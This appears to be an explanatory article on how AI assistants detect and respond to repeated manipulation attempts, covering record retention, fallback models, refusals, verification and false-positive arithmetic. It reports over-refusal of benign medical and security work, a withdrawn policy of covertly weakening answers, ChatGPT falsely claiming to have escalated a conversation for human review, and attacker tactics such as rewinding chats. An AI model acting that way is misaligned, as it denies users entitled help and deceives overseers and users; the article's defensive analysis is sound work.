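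This is closer to a defence against manipulation than safety summaries are, because it covers repeated attempts to get past safeguards. But OpenAI hasn't said how many such attempts it catches, and the system applies to businesses that use its developer interface, not to people chatting in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI also makes exceptions to the promise that staff can't read the text. In its developer documentation, it reserves the right, after written notice, to keep and review a particular customer's flagged content if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

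Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a more direct method, which the company chose first. Since 9 June 2026, it has required data from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had no retention. One reason is that attackers may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. This is obvious from the whole series, even though each prompt may look unremarkable. By default, no employee can read the retained text. If it is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic later decided to soften the rule by letting businesses with zero data retention keep the data on their own servers or with specific cloud providers instead.

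How long a company keeps these records varies enormously:

| Record | Time kept |
|---|---|
| Safety summaries in ChatGPT | Limited, with no figure given |
| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse by developers | Up to 30 days by default |
| Business use of Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content |
| Consumer chats that Anthropic's systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
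| Safety scores for those chats | Up to 7 years |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude receives these scores in later chats, so they seem to be kept for enforcement rather than for the assistant to use. Seven years is still a long time to keep the result of an automated judgement that may be wrong.

### What honest users stand to lose

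A mistaken flag usually affects only one chat, but a mistaken note affects every relevant conversation until it expires. Even a very accurate detector will produce many mistaken notes if real attackers are rare. Suppose one million people use an assistant and 100 of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would produce 90 correct notes and about 1,000 false ones. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a note should make the assistant a little more careful with a few subjects rather than make it refuse requests in general.

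Time limits help for the same reason. If someone with a false note asks two sensitive questions a week, a note that lasts a week affects two answers and one that lasts a year affects about a hundred. A patient attacker can outlast a short note, so the right time limit depends on how patient attackers are likely to be. OpenAI's experts presumably considered this for violence and suicide, but their answer may not suit fraud or hacking.

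Shared accounts create another kind of error, in which an accurate note is applied to the wrong person. If a mother researches poisons for a crime novel and her son later asks about his chemistry homework on the same account, a note about her conversation could make the assistant's answers to him worse. OpenAI lets adults wrongly placed in its teen version prove their age through an outside company, but it has announced no comparable way for users to prove that someone else wrote earlier messages.

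People who need help may also stop asking for it. A user who is afraid of a hospital, an employer or the police may hide suicidal thoughts from an assistant that keeps notes about them, or avoid it altogether. OpenAI's comparison of replies in ordinary chats couldn't detect this, because someone who decides not to write gets no reply to compare. The fear has some basis, because people do read some conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that the company collecting users' data is responsible for informing them. Users probably need more than a vague assurance that the company uses safety systems to decide what to confide.

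EU data protection law also generally lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. A note linked to an account would normally count as personal data, and one about suicidal thoughts would be especially sensitive. In the EU, a company that keeps all its notes secret to avoid helping attackers may therefore have to justify that secrecy case by case.

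Stored information can also reach people outside the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous half-year, though user growth may explain part of the increase. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the earlier 75 requests. It doesn't say whether any of the requests in either period involved safety summaries, but a government can't obtain a note that the company never wrote or has already deleted.

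An attacker can escape much of this by opening a new account. OpenAI tries to detect people who return after a ban, but it doesn't say how well this works. Stronger identity checks would make the record harder to evade, but they would also end anonymity for users with good reason to want it, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. A developer can limit that loss by requiring proof of identity only for an assistant's most dangerous capabilities.

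## What should the product do once it suspects manipulation?

Suspending an account is one of the harshest things a company can do to a user, and suspicion is rarely strong enough to justify it. The shop can't tell whether the kettle customer really spoke to a manager, so it can ask which branch the customer called before deciding. An honest customer can answer in a few seconds.

The responses below are ordered roughly from least to most burdensome for a user who has done nothing wrong. A fallback model is a less capable model that answers when a safeguard blocks the main one.

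| Response | What it stops | What a probing attacker learns | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | Claims that fail a check | Which facts matter | The user answers |
| Answer in less detail | The most harmful part of an answer | Roughly where the detail ends | The user asks a narrower question |
| Switch to a fallback model | Help that only the stronger model can give | That a classifier fired, and often on which subject | The user switches back |
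| Refuse | The whole answer, this time | That this wording failed | The user rewords the request or reports the error |
| End the conversation | Further pressure in that chat | That the chat as a whole went too far | The user opens a new chat |
| Require verification | Anyone who can't prove their role | What counts as proof | The user supplies the proof |
| Suspend the account | All use of that account | That the company noticed | The user appeals |

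How severe a response is depends on the user. A nurse treating a patient may lose more from one refusal than a hobbyist does from a week's suspension.

Cheap responses are useful because they can act on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, c the cost of a response to an honest user, e the share of the harm that it prevents, and H the harm if the company does nothing. The expected loss is:

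L = (1 − p) × c + p × (1 − e) × H

With H at 1,000 and some invented values for the rest, the best response changes with the level of suspicion:

| Response | Cost to an honest user (c) | Harm prevented (e) | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 0 | 0% | Below 0.14% |
| Switch to a fallback model | 1 | 70% | 0.14% to 2% |
| Refuse | 5 | 90% | 2% to 66% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 95% | Above 66% |

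In this example, the company should switch models once the probability of manipulation reaches about 0.14%, but it shouldn't suspend anyone until the probability reaches about 67%. If the possible harm were a tenth as large, the threshold for switching models would rise to about 1.4%. A monitor with only one threshold and one response can't make these distinctions.

### Asking a question or giving less detail

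When the assistant asks a clarifying question, it should ask for a detail that the operator can check or that would change the answer for an honest user. In the refund case, it can ask "Which branch did you call?" because staff can phone the branch. Asking "Why do you want to know?" works badly because an attacker can invent a good reason.

Even a good question reveals something about what the shop is checking. A customer asked to name a branch learns that the name matters and can look one up, so the shop has to confirm the answer with the branch rather than accept it just because it is specific.

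Giving less detail, as in OpenAI's safe completions, still gives an honest user part of what they wanted, but they may not notice that the rest is missing. Someone who asks how to store a chemical safely and gets a general answer may assume that nothing more specific exists. The assistant should therefore tell them that it has left something out and where a professional could find it.

### How Fable 5 hands a request to another model

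Fable 5's classifiers check every request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they also read saved memory, web results and files. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable 5 again.

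At launch, all these requests went to Opus 4.8. Biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8.

Switching back doesn't always work, because the original request is still in the conversation and the classifiers may fire on it again. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying. That helps an honest user whose harmless wording triggered the classifiers, but it also lets an attacker remove a suspicious turn from the transcript. A monitor meant to detect repeated attempts should therefore keep its own record of the original message. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model.

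Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different arrangement for developers. By default, their program receives only a refusal, and they have to request a fallback if they want one. After a switch, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. It recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the text, so it doesn't have to store the text for this purpose. If the classifier fires partway through a reply the user is already reading, the fallback model continues from the partial text.

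Falling back to a weaker model protects only against requests that model can't complete. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That may be true of the hardest ones, but Opus 4.8 could identify the flaws in the Amazon report behind the later dispute over Fable 5. A fallback would be useless for the kettle refund, because a weaker model can issue a refund just as well and may be easier to persuade.

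OpenAI went in the other direction in September 2025, when it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as ones with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Switching to a reasoning model seems a better response to suspected manipulation, since turning reasoning on halved the success of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's test. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since the announcement, so ChatGPT may no longer route conversations this way.

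An attacker who sees an announced switch learns at once that the attempt has failed. Anthropic tries to make such probing expensive by charging developers for some refusals, even when the model has written nothing. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. A refusal at the end of a 50,000-token conversation costs 50 cents, before any discount for stored text, because the developer's program sends the whole history again. A thousand such refusals would cost someone running automated attacks $500, but a person trying a few by hand would pay very little.

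Charging for refusals also means that honest developers pay when their requests are refused by mistake. Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, including biology and the development of competing AI models. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals made before any output, which suggests that its cybersecurity classifier still makes more mistakes.

### When "hello" triggers a switch

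Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users began complaining within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare reported that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Other users complained of switches while editing a security architect's CV and in response to the word "cancer".

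Famulare's session contained no project files, so a suspicious document can't explain the switch. But the classifiers read everything the model receives, which could include instructions the software adds to every session, so the greeting may have had nothing to do with the switch. His experience is also compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because the average could be below 5% even if the switch happens every time for a few people.

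Complaints continued after Fable 5 returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes users who triggered the safeguards by asking about school biology. They received a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad" and might flag safe work. In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its own testing. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to Opus 5.

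Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal from Fable 5. That is plainly right for a question about caterpillars, which Opus can answer perfectly well. Because each mistake by the classifiers does little harm, Anthropic could also tolerate launching with such a large safety margin. If the only alternative had been a refusal, it would have had to narrow the classifiers or delay the release.

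### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a switch occurred for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, under Anthropic's original policy, Fable 5 would answer requests about developing advanced AI models with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

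AI researchers, including some who normally agree with Anthropic about safety, objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to replace the hidden weakening with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

There was a real argument for secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and so produce fewer false positives. On this view, secrecy would have helped most honest users because fewer of them would have encountered the safeguard.

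Secretly weakening answers can harm the few users it affects. A researcher who gets a weakened answer doesn't know to check it, ask another model or complain. They may spend a week on bad code or publish measurements that understate the model's ability. Anthropic also loses the complaints that would help it find false positives, which makes its estimate of how rare they are harder to test. A determined attacker can compare the answers with another model's and may eventually work out what is happening. Hidden logging and closer monitoring avoid these problems because they don't change the user's answer.

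A company can also announce a switch where the user won't see it. Claburn quotes Famulare's report as calling the change to Opus 4.8 silent, despite Anthropic's promise. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* adds that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, which made it harder for outsiders to measure Fable 5's performance. The response that developers receive from Anthropic now includes the name of the model that answered and the general category of the refusal. That seems about the right amount to disclose, because it lets an honest developer see which model gave a poor answer without showing an attacker which words caused the block.

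### Refusing, and ending the conversation

Refusing outright, rather than switching to a weaker model, makes sense when that model would give an attacker much the same thing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy, are blocked. The weaker model's reasoning would presumably be valuable to a copier too. Users can still ask ordinary questions, such as why Claude did something.

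A refusal is weak in a long conversation because the attacker can immediately send another message. Ending the conversation is one way to deal with this. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps, in rare cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, the question of whether an AI system's own interests could matter morally. Anthropic is highly uncertain about that question. It also considers the feature relevant to safeguards.

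Ending the conversation is a limited defence against manipulation. According to AI News' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*, the thread is locked, but the user can immediately start another or branch off from an earlier message. Branching helps users recover a long piece of work, but it also lets an attacker keep the rapport and partial concessions from the first ten turns and try a different eleventh message.

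In one internal evaluation of Fable 5, Anthropic had an automated attacker pursue simple hacking tasks for up to 400 turns, restarting or rewinding the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The evaluation tested its safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much ending a chat helps. A test of that would also need an attacker who can rewind.

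An operator could let users branch a conversation only from a point before the first warning sign. An honest user would still keep most of their work.

Ending chats creates new risks too. If an assistant reads documents from other people, a hostile document might cause it to end the user's conversation. A person in crisis may also write things that look abusive. According to AI News, Claude doesn't end a chat when there are signs of self-harm or urgent danger. An attacker could imitate those signs to keep a conversation open, but the assistant should accept that risk because it can stay in the conversation and still refuse dangerous requests.

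### Proof of a role instead of a claim

A company can verify a user's identity without relying on the chat, much as the shop checks the order record for a manager's approval. Anthropic uses verification for Mythos 5, which it first released to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. It planned separate access for biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. Splitting access by subject limits the damage if the company verifies the wrong person or someone steals a verified account.

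There are also programmes that organisations can apply to:

| Programme | Who can enter | What it opens | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Partners chosen by Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards | Most defenders, including many outside the United States |
| Cyber Verification Program | Applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose | Fewer cybersecurity restrictions on Opus 4.8, and on Opus 5 for organisations already in the programme | Anyone who needs the newer Opus 5.5 for this work |
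| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research | Anthropic's most capable models for internal research | Independent researchers without an organisation, and probably most students |

The entries for the two verification programmes come from Anthropic's help page on Opus 5, which doesn't list the documents applicants must provide. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers for cyber defenders are similar.

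An organisation's nationality can affect its access to a model as much as its competence does. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations at the end of June, it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American partners and its international ones. A hospital in Kenya may need to repair its software as urgently as one in Ohio, but explaining that need in a chat would not gain it access.

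Verification can confirm that someone works for a security company, but not that a particular request is part of their job. An employee might misuse their access, or a criminal might take over their account. The product therefore still needs to monitor verified users, though it can allow requests that would be alarming from an unverified user.

For everyone else, Anthropic takes a less formal approach. Its safeguards for Opus 5 factor in "account trust signals", which the company doesn't define. Such signals could spare a long-standing customer some false positives. But users can't correct a bad score without knowing the reason for it, and if the signals include a history of harmless use, a patient attacker can build one up.

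### A flag that nobody acts on

All of these responses depend on the company connecting its detectors to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined a case where this connection was missing. In May 2025, a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks came to believe, over nearly a month, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT had encouraged these delusions, and Brooks was harmed by them; he wasn't an attacker.

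With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The analysis doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI saw those flags during the conversation, or that the company was running the tools on it at the time. Either way, the problem continued even though OpenAI had tools that could detect it.

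When Brooks himself told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, it replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. A few hours later, it assured him that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. Neither claim was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

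Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He protested that this was a serious report and asked for the safety or legal team, but got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, also failed. His emails were a plainer warning than a classifier could produce, but they didn't reach anyone who would act on them.

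Adler recommends giving the assistant an up-to-date list of its own features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly. He also wants companies to staff their support teams to handle such reports, though he acknowledges that the volume of messages makes this expensive. Honesty about features also matters when a safeguard has wrongly blocked someone, because if the assistant invents an appeal, the user will wait for a decision that nobody is making. An assistant that can't pass on a complaint should say so and give the user the address of a team that can.

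## How can a team measure what a defence stops and what it costs honest users?

A company can learn from a complaint that a safeguard blocked an honest user, but not how often this happens. Published test scores are easy to misread because test sets usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does.

In a test where about 42% of the conversations were jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues' detector caught 92.1% of them, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. In a real product, only one conversation in 10,000 might be an attack. At the same error rates, the detector would then catch about 92 of the 100 attacks in a million conversations, but it would also wrongly flag 2.8% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 28,000. Only about one alarm in 300 would be correct.

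If a is the share of conversations that are attacks, r the share of attacks the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

(a × r) / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 42%, as in the test | 95.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |

A team rarely knows the true share of attacks, so it should do this calculation for several plausible values.

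For half the alarms to be correct at one attack in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to be 300 times lower, at about 0.009%. Such a rate is hard to prove, because a test of n harmless conversations with no false alarms only shows that the true rate is below about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Even with no false alarms, Hu and colleagues' 8,182 safe conversations could only have shown that the rate was below 0.037%. To show that it was below 0.009%, a team would need about 33,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

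### What a second stage or a milder response changes

Suppose a team runs a second check on only the flagged conversations. It correctly identifies 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless conversations as attacks. About 83 attacks and 280 harmless conversations remain flagged, so nearly one alarm in four is correct, but nine more attacks are missed.

That is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that the first detector wrongly flagged are the ones that most resemble attacks. If the second check wrongly confirms 10% of them, 2,800 false alarms remain and only about 3% of alarms are correct. A team should therefore test the second check on conversations that the first detector flagged, not on ordinary ones.

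A weak alarm can still justify a mild response. With the invented costs in the previous section, a 0.33% chance of an attack justified switching to a fallback model but not refusing, and a 23% chance justified refusing but not suspending the account. Staff would need over 2,300 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 28,000 alarms. If each alarm instead triggered a clarifying question that took ten seconds to answer, honest users would spend about 78 hours answering in total.

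### Who gets refused

A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users work in security, and a safeguard refuses 20% of their requests but only 0.1% of everyone else's. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall refusal rate is about 0.3%.

Even within medicine, Claude Fable 5's refusal rates ranged from near zero to near 100%. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on mental health conversations. The other results below come from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026).

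| Test | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Psych | 610 mental health conversations | 0.5% |
| MedXpertQA MM | 400 specialist questions with images | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 2,450 specialist exam questions | 12.4% |
| MedQA | 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| PathVQA | 171 questions about images of tissue | 41.5% |
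| RareBench | 1,122 lists of symptoms of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on the four text tests that Okonkwo and colleagues used. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused mostly basic science questions. Questions from the preclinical part of the exam made up 92.3% of those it refused and 45.1% of those it answered, so a medical student would notice the safeguard more than a doctor asking about a patient. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the RareBench prompt and retried the refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

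These rates date from July, before Anthropic updated its biology classifier, so they are probably lower now. They also come from the developer interface, which doesn't switch to a fallback model by default.

Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 mental health conversations, or 1.6%. Flathers and colleagues found that these refusals were concentrated on psychiatric medication and on requests written in a clinician's voice. Only 69 of the conversations were mainly about medication, so even five refusals among them would be 7%. The other 18 models refused none, though the count covers empty replies marked as refusals and would probably miss a polite written refusal.

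The best measurements of how often assistants refuse security staff come from models from 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software. They refused none of the requests about reading logs. Vague advice counted as a refusal, so some of these students did get partial help.

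Students who said they were authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Removing the claim from those prompts lowered the rate to 13.7%. Treating a claimed role as a mild warning sign may be reasonable, but it means honest professionals are refused more often when they explain their role.

There is even less evidence on fiction writers. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) gives an example of a model refusing to explain how to construct a compelling story that resembles a deception, then offering help with unreliable narrators and suspense plots. This shows the kind of mistake a writer may encounter, but one example is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

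A user's language, like their profession, can affect how often a model refuses their questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused none of the open-ended questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

### What over-refusal tests find in current models

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Two other models judged each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both agreed. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless prompts that models easily mistake for dangerous ones, and StrongREJECT contains harmful requests.

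| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
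| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest hardly distinguishes these models any more, so it is an easy test for a new defence. The harder sets still show large differences, but their prompts are deliberately awkward and the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

A product can look far more permissive than it is if a team counts only the refusals that the model writes itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the six models by that measure, but only the fourth lowest when the classifier's blocks were also counted. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol leave out 146 blocks across all the prompts, so its true rates are slightly higher.

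Counting refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is also unreliable. Jordan found that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across all the prompts, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because its refusals sound more conversational.

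### Honest users in longer conversations

All of those prompts were opening messages, and a model may treat the same request differently later in a conversation. Jordan also asked nine models for negative opinions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these questions when they came first, 10.8% after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and 65.8% after it had refused a more extreme version of the request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 24.7%, 0.7% and 1.7%. A harmless opening question made all nine models less willing to answer these questions, but didn't have that effect on prompts from the public test sets. A team therefore can't rely on over-refusal rates for opening messages to estimate the rates later in a conversation.

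Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated honest users whose first message sounds harmful. They ran 5,970 conversations of two to six turns with each of 14 models. For each request, they listed the harmless pieces of information the user needed, 18 on average, and measured how many the model supplied:

| Model | First reply | First reply, with the purpose stated at once | Whole conversation, after the user explains | Whole conversation, if the user only objects or rephrases |
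|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% |

An honest user can recover most of what the model withheld by explaining, but gets much less by only protesting. A test that stops at the first refusal misses this difference. Explanations also raised harm scores, which run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. The average score for the worst reply in a conversation rose from 2.0 to 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce one bad reply.

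All the simulated users in Zheng and colleagues' test were telling the truth, so a model that accepted every explanation would score well on helpfulness. The test needs a counterpart in which hostile users give the same explanations.

Monitors also need to be tested on long harmless conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) ran several detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats, with thresholds set to catch 90% of attacks in a separate test. One detector flagged 11.6% of the chats when the team set its threshold on attacks with fixed wording, and 20.0% when they set it on paraphrased attacks. Two others flagged none. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% could also flag none of 1,000 chats, and it would wrongly flag about 3,000 in a million. The team had also removed chats containing known unsafe keywords, which excluded many of the conversations the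 detectors were most likely to flag wrongly.

### A near-perfect score for the wrong reason

A detector can learn an accidental pattern in the test data instead of the signs of an attack. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a June working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, reports an example from its own results.

Researchers ran 7,525 automated attacks that escalated gradually against four open models. Software converted each message into a list of numbers, so each conversation became a path through a mathematical space. Simple classifiers then used the shape of the path, such as its total length and changes of direction, to predict whether the attack had succeeded.

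The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the attack program stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, so the classifiers had mostly learned to distinguish short conversations from long ones. Removing the number of turns from the data made almost no difference, because a conversation with more turns also has a longer path.

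When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 70% of the alarms were then wrong. Some signal did remain, and it appeared early, with a score of 0.61 after two turns. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each score into a distance between the two groups:

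d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. A score of 0.991 gives a distance of about 3.35, and 0.70 gives about 0.74. If the squares of the separate contributions add up, the shape accounts for about 5% of the squared distance (0.74² ÷ 3.35²) and length for the other 95%.

The split is only approximate because the second comparison also used different attacks. By the study's figures, it kept all the failed attacks but only about 640 of some 5,200 successful ones, because most of those had ended sooner. More importantly, every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results can't show whether the shape of a conversation distinguishes an attacker from an honest customer.

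Other datasets may have similar faults. If the attacks come from one program and the harmless chats from real people, a detector can learn to recognise the program's style. Hu and colleagues reduce this danger by including harmless conversations that resemble attacks in length and growing complexity. They also report that their detector attends more to late messages in jailbreaks than in safe conversations, which they take as a sign that it has learned to recognise escalation. The same pattern could appear if the jailbreaks were longer, because short conversations have no late messages.

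An easy way to check the data is to train a classifier that receives only each conversation's number of turns, word count or source. If it does nearly as well as the real detector, the team should fix the data before trusting the detector's score.

### Attackers who adapt

A static test replays recorded attacks. It takes few resources to run, and a team can repeat it exactly after every change to the product. But the user's messages are fixed, so if a defence changes the assistant's reply at turn two, the user's next message may no longer make sense.

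Live attack programs solve that problem because they write each message in response to the last reply. Including programs that weren't used to train the defence, as Miah and colleagues did, also tests how well it handles unfamiliar attacks. An adaptive test is harder still, because the tester knows how the defence works, or learns from each blocked attempt, and looks for a way around the defence.

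Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally found that published defences were weaker against attackers who adapted to them than the original tests had suggested. TurnGate, for instance, did much worse once an attack program could retry and change its approach after each block. Hu and colleagues leave such attackers to future work, so they measured their 92.1% on attacks that didn't adapt to the detector.

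### A minimal test plan

A small team could test a defence as follows:

1. Write matched pairs of honest and hostile conversations on the same subject, with similar wording. In the shop, two customers might both claim a manager's approval, but only one branch confirms it. This pair tests whether the product checks the claim. To create sensitive but harmless conversations, the team can do what Miah and colleagues did for their training data: take a harmless request that sounds dangerous and write up to three earlier turns that lead towards it.
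2. Run each pair at several lengths, such as 2, 8 and 20 turns, with the same lengths on both sides. Report each length separately.
3. Repeat every conversation at least five times. Report how many hostile goals succeed at least once, and how many honest users eventually get their answer and after how many tries.
4. Give a few adaptive testers a description of the defence and a fixed number of hours. When the team has repaired what they find, it should bring in new testers, because a repair can stop the known attack and leave the underlying weakness.
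5. Report false positives separately for each group whose work resembles misuse, and for each major language. Count classifier blocks, written refusals and switches to a weaker model separately as well.

The plan takes 12,000 conversations (100 pairs for each of four groups, at three lengths, with five repeats), so software has to play most of the users. If a defence blocks 10% of one group's honest scenarios, the margin of error is about six percentage points. A test of this size can detect a burden as heavy as the one Campbell and colleagues found, but it can't distinguish a 1% block rate from a 2% one. A team with money to spare should write more scenarios before adding repeats. In Jordan's experiment, raising the number of questions from 10 to 60 cut the margin of error for Claude Opus 5 from 19 points to 9, while raising the number of repeats from one to ten cut it only from 13 to 9.

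After launch, staff can estimate false positives by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, as long as the team has told users that people may read them. Missed attacks are much harder to find this way. In the example of a million conversations, the detector misses about eight attacks among the roughly 972,000 it doesn't flag, so a random sample of a thousand of those will almost certainly contain none. The team therefore has to stage attacks on the live product and count how many get through.
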